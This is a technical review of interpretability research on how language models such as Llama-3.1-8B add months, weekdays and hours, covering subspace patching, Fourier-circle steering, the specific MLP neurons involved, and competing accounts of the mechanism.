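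Interventions on a subspace can produce the right answers and a high IIA even when the subspace encodes the wrong variable. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, an older language model, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a subspace that matched a variable for whether one word implies the other, with an IIA of 100%. When they trained another rotation to split this subspace, they recovered the identities of the two words almost perfectly. The subspace therefore encoded two words that the model had yet to compare, rather than the relation between them. The equality network passed this check because they could not recover the identity of the first object from the subspace they had found there. In Llama, the corresponding experiment would try to split the output subspace into a starting month and an offset.

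Researchers can also give DAS deliberately wrong targets by shuffling the months, so that a patch from October, for example, has to produce the answers for May. A subspace that holds the starting month should do badly on held-out pairs, because patching copies October's coordinates and cannot change them into May's. A high score would suggest that the search had found another way to steer the output.

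The test set should contain prompts absent from training, preferably with new wording. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on Alpaca, a language model tuned to follow instructions, in which the IIA stayed around 85% outside the conditions used for training. For calendar questions, the comparison has to allow for Llama's lower accuracy on some templates.

Small subspaces are easier to interpret, so researchers should report how the score changes with the number of dimensions, k, not just the best score. Circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 need five dimensions in total: two each for periods 5 and 10, and one for period 2, which only separates even from odd. If two dimensions did nearly as well as eight, one circle might be enough. In Feucht and colleagues' experiments, the largest k was usually the best, but it is unclear what the extra dimensions contribute. Some may hold information unrelated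 to the shape of the variable.

Finally, researchers can compare patching along each learned direction with patching along its read and ignored parts separately, and with patching the whole activation. For the starting month in Llama, both prompts should have the same offset, so that replacing the whole activation also changes only the month. If the whole patch fails where the subspace patch succeeds, a silent pathway is probably the reason. Separating the read and ignored parts is harder, because the MLP at layer 18 reads the residual stream through 28,672 weight vectors, two for each neuron, so it probably ignores no direction completely. Researchers would have to use only the neurons that matter for the sum, much as Makelov and colleagues used the three attention heads.

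## Testing how the model adds: rotation or ordinary addition

DAS finds the result of a calendar question in a small subspace at Llama-3.1-8B's last token, just after the layer 18 MLP. That subspace could hold February as an angle of 60° on a circle of months or as the sum 14. Feucht and colleagues tested which by moving results between calendar questions and plain addition, because an angle and a sum should have different effects when moved this way.

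They already had some reason to doubt the angle, because their circular probes did not reliably find a circle of answers at that token until layers 22 to 25. The probes could have missed a weaker circle at layer 18, but patching between tasks doesn't depend on finding one.

### Moving results between months and sums

The researchers patched between two tasks by merging the tasks' result subspaces and copying the activation's coordinates in the merged subspace. DAS had trained each subspace on a single task, so it was never optimized to find directions that turn August and six into the number 14. A successful transfer between tasks is therefore harder to attribute to the search than a high score within one task.

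The researchers first patched sums into calendar questions. The activation from "6+8=" should make any months question produce February, whatever month and offset it contains. At layer 18, the output was the predicted month, weekday or hour at least 40% of the time in each task. For months, the success rate was similar to the unaltered model's accuracy on questions with comparable sums. (The researchers used only sums of up to two cycles, because the unaltered model does badly beyond that.)

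After the patch, the model answered the months question with February rather than the number 14. The patch changes the sum, but the rest of the activation still comes from a question about months, and later layers apparently use that context to convert 14 to a month. In the add-then-reduce model, the patch replaces the sum S and leaves the cycle length B unchanged.

Patching months into sums is the better test of rotation. When Feucht and colleagues patched "six months after August" into addition prompts, the model typically output 14, not 2. Across all months questions, the output matched the unwrapped sum more than 60% of the time, counting outputs exactly 100 too high as matches. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but they produced different numbers after patching, as did 3 and 15, which both lead to March. A circle of months has only one point for each pair, so rotation with period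 12 can't explain the difference. The patch also never raised the probability of a month.

A patch with no effect would almost never match the prediction by chance, since only 13 of the 10,000 addition prompts have a sum of 14. But the success rate is well below the 96.6% that DAS reached within the addition task, so the model probably doesn't represent sums in exactly the same way in the two tasks.

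The transfer even worked for questions that the model gets wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B gives the wrong month when asked what comes twenty months after October (June), but patching its activation into an addition prompt can still produce the correct sum, 30. Across the months questions it got wrong, patching produced the correct sum 63% of the time, about the same as the overall rate. The model therefore seems to add equally well on these questions, and it often goes wrong when it converts the sum to a month. This could explain why it does worse on questions that wrap past December, a cause that could not be identified from its ordinary answers alone.

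The patch might still have carried "six" and "August" separately and left the addition to the new prompt. Something like this may happen with hours, where patches into addition are already quite effective at layer 16, two layers before the model combines the inputs. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the input representations transfer well here because hours are also number tokens. For months, the patch works most consistently at layer 18, after the MLP, where DAS can no longer change the starting month by itself, so the patch more likely carried a finished sum. In the hours task, patching at later layers made the addition prompt produce the hour after wrapping instead of the sum.

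### Why 14 can come out as 114

Some patches from "six months after August" raised the probability of 114 as well as 14, and occasionally 114 became more likely than 14. Weekdays and hours produced the same "echo". This fits the periods that the Fourier probes found, which were 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. All of them divide 100, so adding 100 to a number takes it round each circle a whole number of times, and 14 and 114 have the same position on all six.

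For plain addition, the model must have some other way to separate numbers like 14 and 114, because it answers most sums above 100 correctly. A circle with period 200 would be enough, since it puts 14 at 25° and 114 at 205°. A straight line from small numbers to large ones would also be enough. Feucht and colleagues probed only periods up to 150, so they could not have found a circle with period 200.

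In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that neurons in GPT-J often affected the scores of possible answers with a period of about 200. They suggested that this separates two-digit answers from three-digit ones. But the pattern could equally be a straight line, because they examined only the 199 answers from 0 to 198, and a Fourier transform of 199 points would also show a gradual trend mostly as a wave of about that length.

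Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent hundreds in calendar questions because the sums never get that high; the largest for months is 36. This is plausible, although they also connect the echo to their finding that longer periods matter little in these tasks. A circle of period 100 would not distinguish 14 from 114, because they also coincide on it. The model must therefore lack a still longer period or a direct measure of size in the months questions.

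The echo also affects how to interpret the 60% success rate. The add-then-reduce model predicts 14, but the researchers decided after seeing the results to count 114 as a success too. The strict interchange intervention accuracy is therefore lower than 60%. Still, 114 is the error we should expect from circles with decimal periods, but not from a circle of twelve months.

### Steering the sum on several circles

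The patches show that the result subspace carries a sum, but not that later layers read it from the decimal circles. To test this, Feucht and colleagues steered the activation at the last token after layer 18 to a new sum n′. They used the Fourier probes they had trained on plain addition. For each period T, they first took the two probe readings and the radius they imply:

ŝ = w_sin · h + b_sin

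ĉ = w_cos · h + b_cos

r = √(ŝ² + ĉ²)

They then moved the activation to the angle of the new sum, θ = 2πn′/T:

h_new = h + (αr sin θ − ŝ) w_sin/‖w_sin‖² + (αr cos θ − ĉ) w_cos/‖w_cos‖²

Each bracket is the difference between the desired reading and the current one. The factor α enlarges the circle, and setting α = 1 would keep the point at its natural distance from the centre. The formula here comes from the paper's pseudocode. The equation in the main text divides each w by its length instead of its squared length, which would give the desired reading only if w had length one.

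For the question "What month is four months after March?", the sum is 3 + 4 = 7. To change it to 6, the edit rotates the point on the period-10 circle from 252° to 216°, on the period-5 circle from 144° to 72°, and on the period-2 circle from 180° to 0°. The model should then answer June instead of July.

The researchers chose the periods for each task by checking which probe directions overlapped with the result subspace. They steered on periods 2, 5 and 10 for weekdays, on those plus 20 and 50 for months and hours, and on all of these plus 100 for addition. On average, steering moved the probability to the intended answer in all four tasks. The probes' training data contained no calendar questions, so this is good evidence that calendar questions and sums share these directions.

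The steering experiment is weaker evidence about the wrapping step. All the target sums were between 1 and 12 for months and between 0 and 23 for hours, so the model never had to wrap a target around to a smaller number. Steering a month sum to 18 and checking whether the model answered June would have tested both the decimal circles and the wrapping step.

The edit also needed a scaling factor of 10, which puts the points far outside their normal range. Levy and Geva had needed a factor of 19 to edit digit circles in Llama 3 8B. Goodfire acknowledges in its blog that the enlarged circles make the story "compelling, but incomplete". Feucht and colleagues take the large factor as a sign that these features alone may not fully override what later layers compute from the rest of the activation.

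Individual prompts gave much less consistent results than the averages. Steering "seven months after January" worked for most targets, but steering "three months after January" largely failed. Neither question wraps past December, and the model answers both correctly, so difficulty doesn't explain the difference. If later layers depended only on the steered circles, steering should have had the same effect on both prompts.

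### The shift by four for weekdays

Weekdays fit the account less neatly. If Monday is 1, a question asking for two days after Thursday has a sum of 6. But when Feucht and colleagues patched results from weekday questions into addition prompts, the model output 10 instead of 6, and the other sums were also four too high. They therefore treated Monday as 5 when they patched from addition prompts into weekday questions, and this predicted the answers reasonably well.

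Steering worked best with another numbering, in which Saturday is 0, Sunday is 1 and Monday is 2. The two numberings may be compatible, because the weekday edits changed only the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. Those circles determine the last digit of the sum, and the edits left any other information about its size unchanged. If Monday is 5, 67 of the 98 weekday questions have a sum from 10 to 19. Steering one of these sums to 0, 1 or 2 would then produce 10, 11 or 12, which are Saturday, Sunday and Monday if counting starts with Monday as 5. The other four targets also give the same days in both numberings.

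Two unrelated numberings would agree like this one time in seven, so it could easily be a coincidence. Even if it isn't, we don't know why Monday would be 5. The explanation also requires the model to track more than the last digit, because the sums 6 and 16 have the same last digit but belong to different days, 10 not being a multiple of 7. Any method that adds weekdays as numbers has the same requirement.

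### Twenty-eight neurons

If the layer 18 MLP does the addition, some of its neurons should write into the result subspace. Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output vector d lies in that subspace:

ω = ‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖

R is the matrix DAS had learned for the result. An ω of 1 means the neuron writes only into the subspace, and 0 means it writes only outside it. For a random vector and the 16-dimensional addition subspace, ω would be about 0.06. The researchers set a threshold of 0.4 by eye and found that 28 of the 14,336 neurons were above it.

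When the researchers repeated the search with the other tasks' subspaces, they found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All except one of the neurons for hours were among the 28, as were all of those for months and weekdays. The researchers had trained the subspaces separately, so this overlap supports a shared mechanism.

The selection depends only on where a neuron writes, not on whether the model needs it. To test that, they set the activations of the 28 neurons to zero. In a second test, they did the reverse and zeroed every other neuron in the layer 18 MLP:

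| Task | Offsets | Unaltered | Only the 28 | Without the 28 | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 1–7 | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Weekdays | 8–14 | 44.9% | 26.5% | 16.3% | 14.3% |
| Months | 1–12 | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Months | 13–24 | 48.6% | 63.9% | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 1–24 | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Hours | 25–48 | 45.3% | 22.7% | 8.9% | 4.2% |
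| Addition | – | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

The paper's figures for the second cycle of offsets seem to cover both cycles, so the second-cycle rows above are recalculated by subtracting the first-cycle results. For example, the paper gives 64.93% for months with offsets from 13 to 24. That matches 187 of all 288 questions, but no whole number of the 144 questions in the second cycle gives that percentage.

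Removing the 28 neurons cuts accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing the other 14,308 cuts it only to 86%. Within this MLP, addition therefore depends mostly on about 0.2% of the neurons. Reversing the sign of their activations does even more damage than removing them, leaving only 3% of the sums correct. On a circle, reversing the sign moves the result half a turn away from the correct position.

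Without these neurons, the model still gets 37% to 51% of calendar questions with short offsets right, far above chance. Other parts of the model can evidently produce many of the answers, perhaps using more adders in other layers or memorised combinations. The ablation can't rule out that one of these other mechanisms is a rotation. For months and weekdays with longer offsets, accuracy drops nearly to chance, so whatever helps with short offsets does little for long ones.

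Surprisingly, accuracy for months with offsets from 13 to 24 rises from 49% to 64% when only the 28 neurons remain active in the MLP, so some of the other neurons may interfere with these questions. But the same treatment roughly halves accuracy on long offsets for hours, so interference can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers also tried other wordings. For "Today is Monday. In three days, what day will it be?" and similar questions, accuracy was 95% normally, 98% with only the 28 neurons and 50% without them. For a question about the time of a flight, accuracy was 39% normally, 20% with only the 28 neurons and 23% without them. For that wording, the other neurons in the layer matter about as much as the 28.

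### How the neurons combine two numbers

A Llama neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input h, using one input vector called gate (g) and another called up (u):

activation = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

SiLU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes large negative values towards zero.

Feucht and colleagues found that some neurons read each number with a different input vector. In neuron 8887 on the hours task, for example, the gate is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the up value is active when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Both conditions hold for "six hours after 15:00". The neuron multiplies the gate and up values, so it can detect a combination that neither vector could detect alone. By the researchers' criterion, 17 of the 28 neurons are "split" in this way on the hours task.

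The others are "mixed", meaning both vectors respond to both numbers. Neuron 8409 has period 10, and it responds similarly to seven hours after 06:00, seventeen hours after 16:00, and seven months after June. In plain addition, all 28 neurons are mixed, which fits the finding that DAS can't cleanly separate the two numbers there.

Multiplying two waves is a natural way to add on a circle. Suppose x and y are the angles of the starting hour and the offset, and a neuron multiplies a wave in x by a wave in y:

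cos(x − p) cos(y − q) = ½ cos(x + y − p − q) + ½ cos(x − y − p + q)

The first term depends on x + y, which the model has to compute, and the second depends on x − y. A second neuron can cancel the unneeded second term if its p is 90° higher than the first neuron's and its q is 90° lower. Its first term is then the same and its second has the opposite sign, so adding the two neurons leaves only a wave in x + y. If p and q are both 0 in the first neuron, the total is cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which is the clock's formula.

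This calculation is idealised, because SiLU suppresses negative values and real neurons don't follow perfect waves. Feucht and colleagues don't show that their neurons cancel in exactly this way, but they do show that the neurons work in groups. Each neuron's activation rises and falls with the sum at a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and its output vector lies mainly in the plane that the Fourier probe found for the same period. The output vectors of different groups are perpendicular, so the groups don't interfere with one another.

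For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22. Each neuron with period 5 contributes an arrow in that group's plane, scaled by the neuron's activation. The total points roughly to 144°, the position of 22 on the period-5 circle. The totals for periods 2, 10 and 20 likewise point roughly to 0°, 72° and 36°.

Goodfire describes this as solving several small problems in parallel. For 6 + 8, the model would find that the remainder is 0 for period 2, 4 for period 5 and 4 for period 10. This is "base-10 addition" because of the periods, but unlike the method taught at school, it computes a separate sum on each circle and doesn't need to carry a 1 from one circle to the next.

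In the activations for 22, the groups with periods 50 and 100 are almost inactive, and the remaining circles can't distinguish 22 from 2. If the model used only these 28 neurons, it could as easily answer 02:00 as 22:00. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods. Errors in plain addition support this, since most of the extra errors made when the model uses only the 28 neurons occur when both numbers are large.

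The short periods make the answer more precise. Two of the 28 neurons deal only with whether the sum is even or odd. Neuron 10297 fires when one number is even and the other odd, and neuron 1712 responds when both are even. Their output vectors are nearly identical, but neuron 1712's activation is always negative, so the two push the result in opposite directions.

To see why this helps, suppose each circle gives every candidate answer c a score of cos(2π(c − n)/T), where n is the true sum. With n = 14 and equal weight for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, the scores are:

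| Candidate | With period 2 | Without period 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 13 or 15 | 1.07 | 2.07 |
| 12 or 16 | 1.31 | 0.31 |

If these scores were logits, 14 would be about 19 times as likely as 15 with the parity circle, but only 2.5 times as likely without it. Removing the circle wouldn't make the even numbers 12 and 16 more likely. When Feucht and colleagues set just these two neurons to zero on months questions, probability likewise moved from the correct month to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. For February, these are January and March.

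*Assign and Add* (2026) examines the MLP of a small network that, unlike Llama, was trained only on modular addition. The inputs to the MLP's neurons almost perfectly match a sum of two waves, one for each number, whose periods come from the modulus N that the network learned to use. Llama might also have learned circles of 12 for months if calendar questions had been its only arithmetic, but its training text contains far more ordinary decimal numbers, which favours a decimal adder.

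### The clock account

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B all add with the clock algorithm. This is compatible with what Feucht and colleagues found, because the two papers are about different circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark's clock uses circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, while Feucht and colleagues reject a clock with the period of the concept, such as 12 for months. Rotating the period-10 circle by six steps changes the last digit in the same way as adding six, so a model can rotate circles and do base-10 addition at the same time.

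Kantamneni and Tegmark worked out how GPT-J, which has 28 layers, adds two numbers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for the sum, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. To support the middle step, they replaced the last token's activation with one computed from the helix for the sum. At some layers, this restored the answer better than using the activation's top 27 principal components, although the helix uses only nine functions.

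The researchers also studied single neurons and found that about 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough for it to answer 80% of the prompts correctly. The inputs to these neurons varied periodically with a, b and a + b. When the researchers replaced these inputs with fitted waves, the neurons kept roughly 75% of their performance.

They suggest that the MLPs multiply sines and cosines according to the angle-addition formulas, but acknowledge that they could not isolate this calculation in the model. Their evidence shows that GPT-J starts with helices for the inputs and ends with a helix for the sum, so describing the steps in between as a "clock" is partly a guess.

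The evidence was weakest for Llama-3.1-8B. The helix fitted the inputs well, but the helix for the sum had less effect at the last token than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that Llama also uses other algorithms, perhaps because its gated neurons can multiply two quantities directly. The split neurons that Feucht and colleagues later found do this kind of multiplication. They are consistent with a clock on decimal circles, but most respond to particular remainders, and nobody has shown that they implement the formulas.

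When GPT-J answered a sum wrongly, its answer was 10 too low 46% of the time and 10 too high 28% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence against a failure to carry, since answers were no more likely to be 10 too low when the last digits required a carry. They concluded that the problem lies in reading the answer from the helix. The scores of the possible answers have a strong period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the right answer also score highly. Llama similarly confuses 14 with 114 because the circles it uses for months don't separate them.

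### The bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues describe many of the same neurons differently, as simple rules that each make the right answer slightly more likely. They conclude that the model uses neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers.

To get causal evidence, the researchers disabled neurons grouped by the rule each neuron follows. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts where that rule applied by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. The model still answered most of the affected prompts correctly because several other rules also supported the right answer. When the researchers disabled neurons for several rules that applied to the same prompt, accuracy fell much further.

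The two accounts are compatible at the level of single neurons. The parity neurons in layer 18 are clear examples of heuristics, since "both numbers are even" is a simple rule that favours even answers. Nikankin and colleagues looked at what each neuron does by itself, while Feucht and colleagues looked at what neurons with the same period add up to.

The rules about ranges may also supply the information about size that the 28 neurons lack. A neuron that favours results between 150 and 180 doesn't identify the last digit, but neurons of this kind can separate 14 from 114. Nikankin and colleagues found the calculation spread across about 3,200 neurons in 16 layers. Feucht and colleagues searched one layer for neurons that write into one subspace, so they would have missed most of these. Nikankin and colleagues therefore argue that Fourier features are only part of the mechanism.

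The accounts conflict over whether the model has a general procedure for adding. If every rule directly raised the scores of particular answers, the rules for sums would promote number tokens and wouldn't help with months. Patching between tasks shows that layer 18 instead produces an intermediate sum, which later layers can turn into 14 or February depending on the question. This is more like a reusable algorithm than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests, but it isn't necessarily exact. Nikankin and colleagues found that the model answered wrongly because the applicable neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support than on other prompts, not because it lacked applicable rules.

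### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, performs simple tasks, such as adding 36 and 59, by breaking its activations into features and following how these influence one another. *Circuit Tracing* distinguishes three kinds of features: some detect a property of one input number, some act like entries in a lookup table, and some represent a property of the sum, such as being around 92. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a feature that becomes active when the inputs end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers that end in 5.

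The features also differ in precision. According to *Paper of the Day*, a set of notes on the method, some features deal with the last digit, some with an exact range and some with an approximate range. The model can then get the 5 in 95 from the last digits and the rough size from the other features.

This split matches the one in Llama, where short periods determine the last digit and the size has to come from something else. The description as a lookup table still seems to contradict the clock, because a table would have a separate entry for each combination of last digits, such as 6 and 9, making 100 entries, or 55 if order doesn't matter, whereas a clock uses the same formula for all of them.

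Part of the difference may come from the method. A sparse feature is active for only a few inputs, so a set of such features tends to divide a circle into short stretches, as the autoencoders did for weekdays. A smooth circle of last digits could then look like ten separate features, and rotations between two such circles could look like a table of digit pairs. It is equally possible that Haiku stores separate combinations. Researchers could test this by moving the last digits to positions between whole numbers, where a rotation should still give an intermediate result. Anthropic says its method reveals only part of what happens in the model, and Haiku may well add differently from Llama.

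### From the month to a number and back

The edits by Engels and colleagues don't contradict decimal addition at the last token. They changed the starting day or month at its own token, before the model had combined it with anything, and they were made in other models (Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B). Feucht and colleagues found the same kind of circle at the same token in Llama-3.1-8B, and their account requires the model to represent August in some way before converting it to 8.

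How the model converts August to 8 is less clear. An attention head applies a fixed matrix to whatever it copies, which can stretch or tilt a circle of twelve months but can't rearrange it into a circle of last digits, where January (1) and November (11) coincide. Either the head also copies parts of the activation outside the circle, or MLPs at the month's token convert the month to a number first. The edits by Engels and colleagues replaced everything outside the circle with its average and still worked in early layers. If Llama 3 8B adds in the same way as Llama-3.1-8B, this favours the MLP explanation.

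How the model gets from 14 to February is also an open question. Feucht and colleagues observe this step but leave its mechanism for future work. If a circle of months plays a part in the calculation, it would most naturally do so here, because the circle of answers appears at the last token a few layers after the sum. The model might use the circle to reduce 14 to 2, or it might only store February there after the reduction. Moving the point on this later circle and checking the answer would show whether the model uses the circle, but showing whether the circle helps with the reduction would require another test.

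The reduction may also vary between models. Llama 3 8B did much better than Llama-3.1-8B on questions that wrap past December, perhaps because it has a more reliable way of getting from the sum to the month, though the wording and scoring also differed. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and say the mechanism may not exist in others.

They also studied only questions that count forwards, not ones that require subtraction ("What month is four months before July?") or ask for the offset ("How many months are there from July to September?"). In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the neurons important for each arithmetic operation were not important for any of the other three. Counting backwards may therefore use some of the same circles but partly different neurons.

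## Testing the space between the points on a circle

Averaging the activations for each weekday gives seven points. A researcher who draws a curve through them adds all the points in between. The point halfway between Monday and Tuesday might represent midnight, uncertainty about which of the two days it is, or nothing. The edits described so far moved activations from one day to another, so they could succeed in any of these cases. To find out which is true, researchers look for text that produces activations between the days. They also move activations there and measure the effect on later layers.

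### Angle, radius and "very early on Monday"

Engels and colleagues extended their circular edit to positions away from the days. At layer 5 of Mistral 7B, they placed the weekday's activation at 100 angles and 21 radii, from the centre out to twice the circle's normal radius, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average, as before. For each of the 2,100 positions, they recorded which day had the highest logit. This day depended on the angle, so they concluded that Mistral encodes the starting day in the angle.

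The sweep is evidence that the model uses both coordinates, because using only one would have produced straight bands of answers across the disc. But it can't show whether the angles between the days have a meaning of their own. Only seven answers were possible, so the disc had to divide into regions. Seven separate directions, one per day, would produce the same slices if the model answered each position with the day nearest in angle.

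In the researchers' plots of ordinary text, the days clustered at the corners of a heptagon and the months at the corners of a dodecagon, with nothing between neighbours. They therefore wrote phrases that should fall in the gaps, such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected Mistral's layer 30 activations for these phrases into the plane of the unmodified weekday names. "Very early" moved each day towards the one before it and "very late" towards the one after. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects.

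The shifts are in the directions we would expect if the circle represents continuous time. However, the researchers did not test whether the model uses the shifts, or compare them with the effect of words unrelated to time.

### Steering along a fitted curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) built the curve explicitly and moved activations along it. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 49 weekday questions, took the activation at the last token after layer 28, and reduced it to 64 principal components. They then averaged the activations of all questions with the same answer and joined the seven averages with a periodic cubic spline, a closed chain of cubic polynomials, one for each gap, whose slopes and curvatures match where they meet. The spline passes exactly through the seven averages, and the smoothness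 condition determines its path between them.

They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For each answer, they averaged the output distributions, which had one entry for each day and an eighth for all other tokens. They then took the square root of each entry and again joined the seven resulting points. The straight-line distance between two such points is proportional to the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The Hellinger distance between certainty about Tuesday and an even split between Tuesday and Wednesday is 0.54.

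For every pair of days, the researchers then moved the activation from one average to the other in 50 steps, either along the spline or in a straight line. Going from Monday to Thursday along the spline, probability passed through Tuesday and Wednesday in turn. On the straight line it tended to jump between days that aren't neighbours, which they call "teleportation". They got similar results for months, for letters of the alphabet and for people's ages:

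| Task | Correlation with output distances: spline | Straight line | Departure from the output curve: spline | Straight line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The first two columns of numbers compare distances between the averages with distances along the output curve. The last two add up how far the outputs strayed from that curve during steering, so lower is better. On average, outputs strayed 2.8 times as far with straight lines as with splines.

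The researchers also worked backwards, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the path they found matched the activation spline with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. They searched only for activations that gave the chosen outputs, so the match is some independent support for the spline.

These results show that the spline is a better route between two days than a straight line, but they provide much less evidence about whether positions between neighbouring days mean anything. The correlations involve only the averages. Between the averages, the output curve is an interpolation too, so the researchers also constructed the supposedly natural output halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday.

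Steering at layer 28 of a 32-layer model would probably look smooth even if the model never produces a halfway activation by itself. If the logits depend almost linearly on the activation at that depth, a blend of two activations gives a blend of their logits. Suppose Tuesday's logit is 6 higher than Wednesday's at one end and 6 lower at the other. A quarter of the way along, Tuesday's is 3 higher, which means odds of 20 to 1, and halfway the two are equal.

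The jumps on the straight line suggest that the loop bends into further dimensions, as Modell and colleagues observed in Mistral, and that the line misses the days in between. If the loop were a flat circle, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday would lie in the direction of Tuesday and Wednesday, so linear logits would still favour those two days. The spline passes through every day by construction. A useful control would be a spline through the days in a shuffled order, which might give equally smooth transitions in that order if each day has a strong component of its own.

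Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the output directly instead of an intermediate quantity in the calculation. If the edit were made much earlier in the model, later layers could treat positions between the points differently.

### Seven steps around the ring

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, fitted the same kind of spline at the weekday's own token after layer 2. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, using 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" with each of the seven days. To steer a sentence to a position u on the ring, they replaced its activation a with

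x = a + σ(u) − c

where c is the average activation for the day in the sentence and σ(u) is the point on the spline. The formula changes the day but keeps whatever distinguishes this sentence from the average one.

The main experiment did not use questions about weekdays, because a prompt that calls for a weekday might itself force the model into one of seven states. The seven days together have 74% of the next-token probability in the questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used, but only about 2% in the new sentences.

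Equal steps around the ring changed the output at the end of the sentence by very different amounts. The output barely changed near each weekday but changed quickly between weekdays, so a plot of the accumulated change looks like a staircase with seven steps. Steering at layer 28 instead gave a smoother slope.

A staircase in the output probabilities alone would be weak evidence, because softmax produces one whenever the logits are far apart. But the researchers also measured the activations at layers 3 to 31 after steering at layer 2. The contrast between the days and the gaps between them was already present in these activations and grew from layer to layer.

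They then repeated the experiment on the weekday questions. Steering the weekday's token at layer 2 again produced steps, and steering the last token at layer 28 was again smooth. The different prompts therefore don't explain the disagreement with Wurgaft and colleagues. Besides being at different depths, the layer 2 edit changes the starting day, while the layer 28 edit changes the answer. The two layers can't be compared directly at the last token, because at layer 2 that token doesn't yet contain the answer.

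The steps are also evidence about how the model might calculate. If it only rotates the starting point, adding two days to a point a quarter of the way from Monday to Tuesday should give a point a quarter of the way from Wednesday to Thursday. Steps fit better with a model that rounds the starting point to one of the seven days early on, although it could still rotate the result afterwards.

### Measuring sensitivity with the Jacobian

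Moving along the ring tests only one direction at each point. To measure how strongly later layers respond to small changes in any direction, Gupta and colleagues used the Jacobian, a table of derivatives. The entry J_ij gives the rate at which coordinate i of the layer 28 activation changes when coordinate j of the layer 2 activation changes. In Llama this table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Its Frobenius norm combines all the entries into one number:

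‖J‖ = √(Σ J_ij²)

Nudging the early activation by a tiny distance ε in a random direction typically moves the later activation by ε‖J‖/64, where 64 is the square root of 4,096. A low norm therefore means that small disturbances in any direction have little effect. The researchers estimated the norm from random directions at 56 angles and 17 radii, out to 1.6 times the ring's radius.

In Llama, the resulting map has seven minima, one at each weekday. The regions of low sensitivity extend outwards beyond the ring like spokes. Earlier work had found that activations from ordinary text tend to lie on plateaus where small changes have little effect, with sharp boundaries between them. On that basis, the seven days look like normal states of the model, with boundaries in the gaps between them.

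The strength of the pattern depends heavily on the direction of the nudge and on the model. This table gives the sensitivity between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days, so 1 means no difference:

| Direction of the nudge | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, outside the ring's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
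| All directions (Jacobian norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

Llama and Mistral respond very unevenly along the ring. But in the norm, which averages over thousands of directions, the gaps between days are only 12% more sensitive than the days in Llama, and GPT-2 XL shows almost no difference. Averaging dilutes an effect concentrated along the ring, but if the gaps were outside the model's normal range, the extra sensitivity should appear in most directions. The evidence for steps is therefore stronger than the evidence that the gaps are outside that range.

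The logits of the weekday tokens contribute a large part of the pattern of seven minima but don't fully explain it. Steering around the ring changes these logits a great deal, even when no weekday is a likely next word. When the researchers removed 14 weekday tokens from the output (each day with and without a leading space), the signal weakened substantially, but the seven peaks remained. Each weekday's logit changed most near its own day, so it peaked once per turn. The tokens that peaked seven times per turn had nothing to do with weekdays, and their output vectors were no closer to the weekdays' vectors than those of random tokens were.

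Gupta and colleagues add that it is still unclear what causes plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies normal activations. The gaps might also be sensitive because the spline takes the wrong route through them. The test would miss any intermediate states slightly to one side of the curve. The researchers reply that such a failure would still matter to anyone who interprets or steers along a fitted curve.

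Finally, an activation containing a continuous quantity could still produce a staircase, because later layers could round the quantity to the nearest day when a sentence requires only the day. The researchers therefore looked for something the positions between the days might represent.

### Does the ring tell the time?

If the ring represents continuous time, one day covers about 51° and one hour about 2°. An activation for 11 p.m. should then be more than 20° further around the ring than one for noon on the same day.

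Gupta and colleagues tested this in Llama with sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", using 22 clock times and all seven days. Time of day strongly affected the activation at the weekday's token, but 99.8% of the variation among the averages for different hours lay outside the plane of the weekday ring. The first principal component mostly followed the time of day, and the second and third contained the weekdays.

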